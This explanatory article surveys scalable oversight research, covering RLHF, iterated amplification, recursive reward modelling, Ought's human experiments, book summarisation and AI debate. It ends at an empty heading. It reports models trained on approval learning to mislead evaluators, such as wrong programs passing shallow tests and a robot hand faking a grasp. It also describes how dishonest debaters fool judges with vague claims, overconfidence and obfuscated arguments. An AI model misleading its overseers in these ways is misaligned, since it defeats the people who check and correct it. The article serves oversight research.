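# How scalable oversight research moved from amplification and debate toward checkable outputs

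## What problem is scalable oversight meant to solve?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot do or directly judge well. Developers shape much of what an AI system does by rewarding outputs that a judge prefers, so if the judge prefers the wrong outputs, the system learns the wrong behaviour. The two main proposals in 2018 were iterated amplification, in which a person judges with the help of copies of the AI, and debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge. By 2024 some researchers were instead training models to write answers that a weaker judge could check.

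### Training on human judgments

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so as to collect more. In a game the score can serve as the reward. A backflip has no score, though almost anyone can recognise a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a practical way to turn that recognition into a reward. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. Now and then a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number *r*, chosen so that the totals explain the person's picks:

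P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73%. The robot then practises to maximise the predicted reward while the person keeps comparing new clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching the robot to backflip took about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation.

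Developers now apply the same method to language models, the programs behind chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person compares two written answers instead of two clips. They only have to recognise good work, not produce it, which is the method's great attraction but also its weakness, because anything they approve of is rewarded. In one of OpenAI's trials, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the image to help the evaluators judge depth. Paul Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control*, on the website Arbital, makes the general point using the example of an AI that plans parties. If the AI plans parties better than its user does, training will push it toward plans that look good to the user,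 whether or not they are good.

Suppose a shop owner who cannot program asks an AI for bookkeeping software and gets back twenty thousand lines of code. She enters a few invoices, sees the right totals and accepts it. The program mishandles refunds that straddle two tax years, but she won't find out until the tax office contacts her. The problem is worse if her acceptance is also used to train the AI, because a program that works only on the kind of invoice she tries then earns as much reward as one that always works. A program that stops and reports that it cannot reconcile two refunds might earn less than either.

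*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects people's ability to catch its mistakes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. A pilot study had shown that such people typically try two or three simple tests, so the experimenters trained the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, out of an average of 34. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after, although they spent slightly longer on the later ones. The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions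 and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on tests that the programs passed.

The experimenters built the shallow reward themselves, but a parallel experiment on reading comprehension used rewards learned from real human judgments. In that experiment, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often. The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had minutes rather than hours, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, but one would expect an effect in the same direction wherever approval and correctness differ.

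### From costly supervision to supervision beyond one's ability

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. (The abstract calls it "scalable supervision".) The problem is that a system's true objective can take too long to evaluate often during training. In the paper's example, a robot cleans offices, and its true objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the trainer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug.

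"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggested letting the robot see the true reward on a small fraction of its attempts, so that it could learn which easily observed signs to trust and under what conditions. The paper proposed a first experiment that would reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task. This approach assumes that the careful inspection used to determine the true reward is accurate.

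*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) dropped that assumption. It described tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's. By 2022 this harder case had become the definition. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, though it cites the 2016 paper, which had framed the problem as one of cost.

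The term "scalable oversight" still has two meanings. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses it for both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. More or faster reviewers would solve the first problem but might not help with the second, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

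Researchers disagree about which of the two problems is more pressing. A forum post from July 2024, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the central case is an AI taking many actions, when people could eventually understand any one of them but lack the resources to do so for each. Events since then have supported this view. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The researchers expect the volume of such output to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

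In practice, the cost of human review tends to lead to the second problem, a judge weaker than the AI it oversees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that human review of every action costs too much, so developers hand the judging to cheaper AI models, which will typically be weaker than the model they oversee. Weaker judges are therefore an ordinary feature of training, even before AI surpasses every human expert.

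### Three things a researcher can change

A researcher can try to make the shop owner's verdict more reliable in three ways. The first is to make her a better judge, for instance by giving her AI assistants that break the program into pieces and answer her questions about them. The second is to change how she reaches a verdict, by having a second AI look for faults while the first defends its work. The third is to change the form of the answer, by training the model to write programs and explanations in which someone like her would notice a mistake. These correspond roughly to iterated amplification, debate, and what Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call checkability training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

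These methods match the three categories only roughly. Splitting a question into parts helps the judge but is also a procedure, and a debater who exposes a fault also changes what the judge has to read. Some work falls outside all three categories. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes training a "more judgeable model" from setting several AIs to argue, but its own proposal is a protocol that makes an AI act cautiously once it is in use. Judging by the dates alone, 2018 for amplification and debate and 2024 for Kirchner and colleagues, research seems to have moved from better judges and better procedures to better answers, but this still has to be tested.

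### Solving and checking

All of these methods assume that judging an answer takes less ability than producing it. Computer science has a precise version of this idea in the classes P and NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku is the usual example. A child can check a finished grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, but solving the puzzle may take an adult hours. As puzzles grow larger, checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, while no known method solves every large puzzle in polynomial time.

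*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the complexity classes P and NP as an analogy for training. P corresponds to tasks that a person can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that she can't do but can judge from the result, such as a backflip. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where she can't reliably judge the result either, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for her to find.

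How easily a judge can check an answer depends largely on what the answer includes. A judge told only that a sudoku has a solution must solve it to know whether that is true, but a judge given the filled-in grid can check it directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to AI. It assumes that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It concedes that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. How far it holds is in dispute, and the sudoku suggests one difficulty, because there is no known proof that a puzzle has no solution that is as short as a filled-in grid. Software raises a similar problem. A single input that makes a program fail proves that it has a bug, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has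 none, which is what someone relying on the program needs to check.

Terms from the theory of proofs make it possible to define a good check precisely. The *prover* is the stronger model, which gives an answer and reasons meant to convince. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides whether the answer is right; Kirchner and colleagues call it the verifier. *Ground truth* is a known correct answer that an experimenter can use to score both. Ground truth is often unavailable for the tasks that motivate the research, so experimenters usually work with problems whose answers they know and the judge does not.

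*Completeness* means that the judge accepts a helpful prover's correct answers. *Soundness* means that the judge rejects wrong answers, even those a prover wrote to deceive. A judge needs both properties, since one who accepts everything is complete and one who rejects everything is sound. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, a failure of soundness that arose even though nobody had trained the model to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues' formal definition requires both properties without exception, but only against deceivers from the same family of models as the helpful prover. In experiments, they settle for high rates of accepting correct answers and low rates of accepting wrong ones. An answer that meets both conditions is *checkable* relative to a particular judge.

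That judge may be a machine, in which case an answer can be checkable even if no person can follow it. In its announcement *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic reported the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Its model Claude wrote the proof over 11 days in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A mathematician can rely on the result without following the argument, as long as she has read the formal statement and agrees that it expresses the theorem correctly. Conversely, a lawyer's memo on an unsettled point of law can be clear to another lawyer in every line even though no program can certify it.

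The second quality, *legibility*, is how easily a person can follow a solution and notice its errors. Kirchner and colleagues measure it by how accurately people judge solutions under a time limit. They describe this as one measure among many and warn that checkability might not capture everything people want from legibility. Their judge, a small language model used as a stand-in for people, falls somewhere between Lean and a human reader. It reads ordinary written solutions and can be fooled. The shop owner would likewise have to ask for passing tests and readable code separately. In Wen and colleagues' study, the same training made incorrect programs better at passing the evaluators' tests and harder to read.

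## How was iterated amplification meant to build a stronger judge?

Iterated amplification would give the shop owner copies of the model she is training as assistants. Each copy can answer one small question about her bookkeeping program, such as which part handles refunds or what date it books them under. The model then learns to produce by itself the answer she and the copies worked out together, which makes its copies more useful the next time.

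### One round of training

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and thinks of a smaller question that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks a few more, then combines the replies into an answer to the original question. X trains on the original question paired with the combined answer, so that it learns to produce the answer in a single step. The cycle then repeats with the improved X.

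At first X answers at random, so only the questions H can answer alone get correct answers. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions that split into ones X can already answer. X learns those answers too, and the range of questions keeps widening.

One of the paper's test problems makes the steps easy to follow. A permutation is a rule that sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, never sending two to the same place. Suppose the rule, written σ, sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 back to 1. H can look up a single application of the rule but has to find out where 1 lands after eight. Eight applications are the same as four followed by another four:

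σ⁸(1) = σ⁴(σ⁴(1))

To find where 1 lands after eight applications, H asks one copy of X where 1 lands after four, and the copy replies 6. H then asks another copy where 6 lands after four, and it replies 2. X trains on the original question with 2 as the target answer. The training example doesn't include the intermediate 6.

X had learned the fourfold answers in the same way, from pairs of twofold answers, which H can find without help by doing two lookups. Each stage doubles the number of applications X can handle. It first learns two or three, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. If X is right on 98% of fourfold questions and its errors are independent, H will get two correct replies only about 96% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly in this way from one level to the next, but the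 model still learned.

In realistic use, nobody would have a list of correct answers to train on. What counts as a good answer would depend on how the person splits the question and weighs the replies. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate construction costs, compare waiting times and look for groups of passengers a design would serve badly. The person would decide how much money a shorter wait is worth, and the hope is that the model would learn such value judgments as well as how to estimate. Training instead on how transit systems actually turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new data point.

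Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy. The teamwork can be slow and wasteful, because even a small improvement over a single copy gives the model something to learn from. But the team must keep outperforming a single copy as the questions get harder. According to Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a model trained this way with unlimited data, computing power and time would answer as an enormous tree of people would, with each person consulting others below them. He argues that whether such a tree could do everything one might want from an advanced AI depends on whether people can always break a task they can't solve into easier ones. If some problems need a sudden insight that no tree of people can reproduce, amplification can't solve them.

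### Experiments with a program in the person's place

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with known answers. One was the permutation problem. In the other four, the model had to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label attached to a group of connected points. Instead of a person, a hand-coded program played H and split each question by a fixed recipe.

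The researchers used even this program sparingly. They trained a second model to imitate how it split questions and combined replies, then used that model to generate the training data for X. During training, they called the program between 6,000 times, for the chain of definitions, and 24,000 times, for distances in a network. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of labelled examples to learn the same tasks. The amplified model learned all five tasks, but needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

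Iterated amplification reduced the work required of the expert. X still had to train on a very large number of questions and answers, but no expert had to supply them, and an expert who knew only how to split a question was enough to train X to answer the whole question. However, the test conditions were very favorable. Each task came with an exact recipe for splitting it, and the program received correct replies whenever it looked up a basic fact. The paper notes that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

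The finished model also no longer has to split the question into parts. When asked where 1 lands after eight applications, it answers 2 without showing any steps, and it may never have worked out where 1 lands after four. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it is a drawback for someone who has to rely on the answer. They could ask the model for the answers for four applications and check whether they fit together. However, while the method gives the judge more help during training, it doesn't reward the model for making its answers readable or showing how it reached them.

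### Assistants that help to evaluate

A month after that paper appeared, Leike and colleagues proposed a variant called recursive reward modelling, in which the assistants help the person evaluate another model's work. The person first trains a simple model on feedback she can give unaided. That model then helps her evaluate the work of a second, more capable model, the second helps her evaluate a third, and so on.

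The main example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to score each draft by reading it in full, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train a model for each in the same way, from feedback. For a model that runs experiments and writes research papers, the assistants would act as peer reviewers.

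Here the person and her assistants give the model a score, rather than an answer to imitate as in the permutation example. This lets the model find work that nobody on the team could have produced, but it also lets the model exploit whatever the team forgot to check. Leike and colleagues therefore insist that the evaluation cover every aspect of the work that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending follows from its beginning, the next model may write endings that don't. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list what to check and another point out what the list is missing. The two papers' methods overlap, however, since Leike and colleagues regard their scheme as a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use a learned reward.

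Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from level to level. An assistant that misreads plots will mislead the person scoring novels, and the novel-writing model trained on her scores may then assist with another task. If the designers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, by showing that the first model is sound and that each sound model makes the next one sound. Leike and colleagues suggest reducing the errors by using several assistants at once or by training them to look for each other's mistakes, but they don't promise that this will work.

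### Ought's experiments with people

Models in 2018 were not capable enough for experiments with open-ended questions, so Ought, a non-profit research organisation, used people instead. It set out to test whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces when each person sees only a little of the whole, an idea it called factored cognition. Each participant stands in for one copy of the model, which makes it possible to test the assumption behind amplification.

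In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each, many of them from AI research organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most questions were unfinished when the session ended. The organisers felt confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. The slowness made evidence time-consuming to collect, but it doesn't by itself count against amplification, which doesn't need efficient teamwork and can use as many copies of a model as its owner will pay for.

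In a second set-up, people solved mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before passing notes and code to someone who had not seen it. Ninety-eight people signed up, took 281 turns on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player later recalled needing the full ten minutes just to read a ten-page document of earlier attempts. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that the approach was less efficient than one person working alone. One of the organisers thought this showed little about the larger question, since the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software could each have caused the poor result. Some players could not have solved the puzzles on their own either, and 15 of the 40 puzzles got fewer than five turns.

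From March 2019 Ought had its participants split up the task of evaluating answers rather than producing them, much as Leike and colleagues had proposed. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting any interesting task had required enormous trees of subquestions. If experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from pieces. And a model that can't imitate a demonstration perfectly needs feedback on which departures from it are bad, which has to come from judgments rather than the demonstration itself.

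In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album without reading the review. The judge could read only 650 characters in total. Two experts had read the review, one honest and the other trying to convince the judge of a wrong answer, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which another judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe, until someone felt able to choose without asking more questions. One such tree of questions ran for more than two months, involved 22 people and 195 assignments, and never reached an answer. In October 2019, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably. Players had not found good strategies on their own, and one careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win.

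### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought simplified the task for the last experiment in this series, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. One of Ought's staff read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations. A second person added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges then saw one step each, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The experimenters counted a claim as accepted only if every step passed.

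The experimenters collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Each argument had three versions: the bare claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims that each had their own quotations (depth 2). The experimenters had to choose how to merge several judges' estimates of a step and how high the result had to be for the step to pass. The results below use the best choice for each depth.

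| Version of the argument | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2: subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Soundness looked good, with one false claim in 25 accepted, but completeness was poor. The judges rejected more than half of the true claims, and rejecting everything would have given an accuracy of 51%. The experimenters also chose the passing marks after seeing the data, which inflates the figures. The best-performing rule for depth 2 in effect let a single very sceptical judge reject a claim. Under two other rules that Ought tried, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, including the false claims.

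Under one of the less favourable rules, judges wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics excited him. He was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttal could only quote from the review, and no quotation could show that this evidence was missing. In another case, the false claim was that a film's activists were at high school. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were older was too scattered across the review to fit in a 200-character quotation.

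Better rules might fix some of this, and Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words. The design also had faults. The people who built the arguments knew the experiment's purpose, and the judges at depth 2 sometimes saw more text than those at depth 1. Even so, the results at the two depths did not clearly differ. This is disappointing because amplification needs deeper splitting to help weak judges get right what they would otherwise get wrong, and an experiment with trees this small could not show that it does. Judging every step well may not be enough either, since amplification also has to handle obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with an untraceable flaw. Researchers later ran into these while testing debate.

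Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019. Machines could not yet take over the splitting. When Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from that year, to break estimation problems into parts, its steps matched those of people 15% of the time. The organisation turned to building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still lists factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among the methods that machines would probably need to exceed human reasoning, but calls them "yet unproven". Ought hoped that a working product would become a place to test them. Elicit grew into a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers, and in 2022 Ought argued more broadly for supervising how a model reasons instead of only its results. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a company, with $9 million in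 funding and most of Ought's staff, and that its own operations would be minimal for the next few years. Elicit had more than 200,000 users a month by then, but the question Ought had set out to answer was still open.

### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI ran a larger trial, this time with a capable model, in a team managed by Christiano and Leike. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise entire novels. The people supervising it had not read the books. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks the researchers gave them instead.

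A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, the program joined ten to thirteen of the summaries, the model summarised the result, and so on until one summary covered the book. The cuts followed a fixed rule, so splitting the task required no learning. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or picked the better of two, and the model trained on their choices through the same kind of reward learning that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. A person working near the top level relied on the model's summaries of everything below, and in that sense the model helped her judge its work.

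To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15% scored a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than people's. They contained many of the important events but often read as a list of them. Still, this was the first experiment on real text in which people trained a model to do a recognisable version of a job that would have been far too expensive to supervise directly.

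Splitting the book caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Such a mistake could reach the final summary because the researchers told people to compare each summary only with the text directly below it. A person checking a higher-level summary would see a marriage proposal in the text below and, following the instructions, prefer the version that kept it. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let people consult the original text, but the models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and consulting the original would have made the task harder for people too.

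Other errors would be harder to fix by checking. A growing resentment between two characters may appear in details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The theme would then be lost even if every summary described its own passage fairly. Ought's judges had run into the same problem with the activists' ages, on a single page of text.

Training on the whole tree, including the upper levels where a person depends most on the model's help, gave no better book summaries than training on just the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them. The last of the large models trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspected that muddled input was partly responsible, since people agreed less about which summary was better when the source text was less coherent, but they could not rule out a bug or bad luck. Most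 of what the model learned seems to have come from the bottom two levels, where people read the book itself or summaries one step removed from it.

Wu and colleagues also left out the last step of amplification. They never trained a single model to go straight from a book to its summary, partly because none of their models could read a whole book at once. As a result, the tree of smaller summaries remained. A reader who doubted the proposal of marriage could trace it through each level of summaries to the original passage, in which a man asks for a dance.

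## What did debate promise, and where did it run into trouble?

Debate gives the shop owner a second AI, as capable as the one that wrote her program. This second AI is rewarded for convincing her that the program is faulty. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in May 2018, five months before the paper on amplification, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

### The game

Debate is a zero-sum game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which of them said the most useful true things. A model learns to win more often by playing many games against copies of itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go. After training, a user can ask the model a question and get the answer it has learned to defend, without holding a debate.

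Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge may never hear that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii mid-debate, even if it is the best choice, because giving up Alaska concedes that Bob had a better answer.

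The full case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, objection and reply. A debate follows one path through the tree. That path can be good evidence about the whole tree because the debaters choose it. Each debater attacks the other's case where it looks weakest, so if that attack fails, the rest of the case would probably have held up too. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move can estimate which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them finish a game and counting the score.

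Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They think experiments must determine whether it holds in each setting, but they also give a mathematical example in which it does.

### Counting primes by halves

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to count the primes in a long range, so the rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then has to split that half and give a count for each part.

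| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits her claim | Half Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

After four splits, the only claim left is that 9 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing 9 by 3. Wherever Alice had put the extra prime, Bob could have picked the half that contained it. If she had said six and split her claim truthfully, he would have had no false half to pick. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a dispute over about a billion numbers takes 30 splits.

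But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. Irving and colleagues' theory assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it ignores the computation this takes. Most of debate's later theoretical difficulties come from that assumption.

### From P to PSPACE

A judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If one AI supplies a solution and the judge checks it, they can answer the questions in NP. If a second AI may then object, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. In symbols, the answer is yes when

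∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict. The formula reads "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge sides with Alice". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and computer scientists believe that each addition brings harder questions within reach. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting primes over ranges far too long to go through one number at a time.

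The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to inspect grows at most logarithmically with the problem's size. For a calculation of a million elementary logic steps, their method needs about 23 bits. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob gives the position of one he says is wrong, and the judge reads that position, the disputed result and its two inputs. This proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

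Irving and colleagues don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but the results give hope that a weak judge won't necessarily limit what a model can learn.

Their one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which ones to reveal. With six pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when debaters chose the pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the debaters could not falsify a pixel, and Irving and colleagues point out that debate depends on facts of this kind. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Debaters who use ordinary language also have many more ways to mislead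 than debaters who can only reveal pixels.

### Debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop them.

Some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers responded by making each side list its claims and objections, then continuing the debate on one of them. A dishonest debater could still use a list of true claims to suggest something false, so they let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. Dishonest debaters could also gain an advantage by overstating probabilities. If the honest debater correctly gives a statement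 a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98 times out of 100. The researchers therefore replaced a simple win or loss with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Dishonest debaters also made vague statements early on, then later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. In a debate between AIs, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy doesn't know where the debate has gone since, so it can't adapt its answers. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which leaves a fixed flaw to attack, or risk contradicting itself. With unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be so long that checking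 them takes exponential time.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. If her answer is wrong, she soon has many plausible claims, a lot of them false, and can use them to support almost anything. Neither she nor her opponent knows which ones are false.

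Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number from a code-breaking challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that it does, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. Such tests can establish that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

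1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has none.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeated halving, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of this size. The game is like the prime-counting one, except that Bob no longer knows which half to pick. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that she can't tell which. Spot-checking is unlikely to help the judge, because every step in the honest proof is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

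Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence when checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments had also grown long and fragile. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument already contained about 30 statements, and the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for any one statement was about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement. These worked examples don't measure how often judges were fooled, but they show that a person can deliberately build such arguments about ordinary questions.

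If the honest debater can't tell where the flaw is, he can only check steps at random. Random checks work when the argument is short, or when its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, much less than the PSPACE or NEXP that debate had promised. MA is named for Merlin, the prover, who provides a single proof, and Arthur, the judge, who has polynomial time to check it and may choose at random which steps to examine. If the answer is yes, some proof must convince Arthur with a probability above two-thirds, and if it is no, every proof must have less than a one-third chance of convincing him. Arthur can make errors much rarer by repeating the check.

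MA has no opponent and no exchange of arguments, so the judge's role is close to checking a written answer. Barnes and Christiano noticed that the debaters could therefore write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human checker look for mistakes, given enough computing power to check that many steps.

Barnes and Christiano worried that many important decisions depend on expert knowledge that can't be put into an argument a layperson could verify step by step. An expert can be justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write such an argument, because some of the confidence comes from experience with many similar cases and the expert's concepts may have no short translation.

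### Writing the argument out in full

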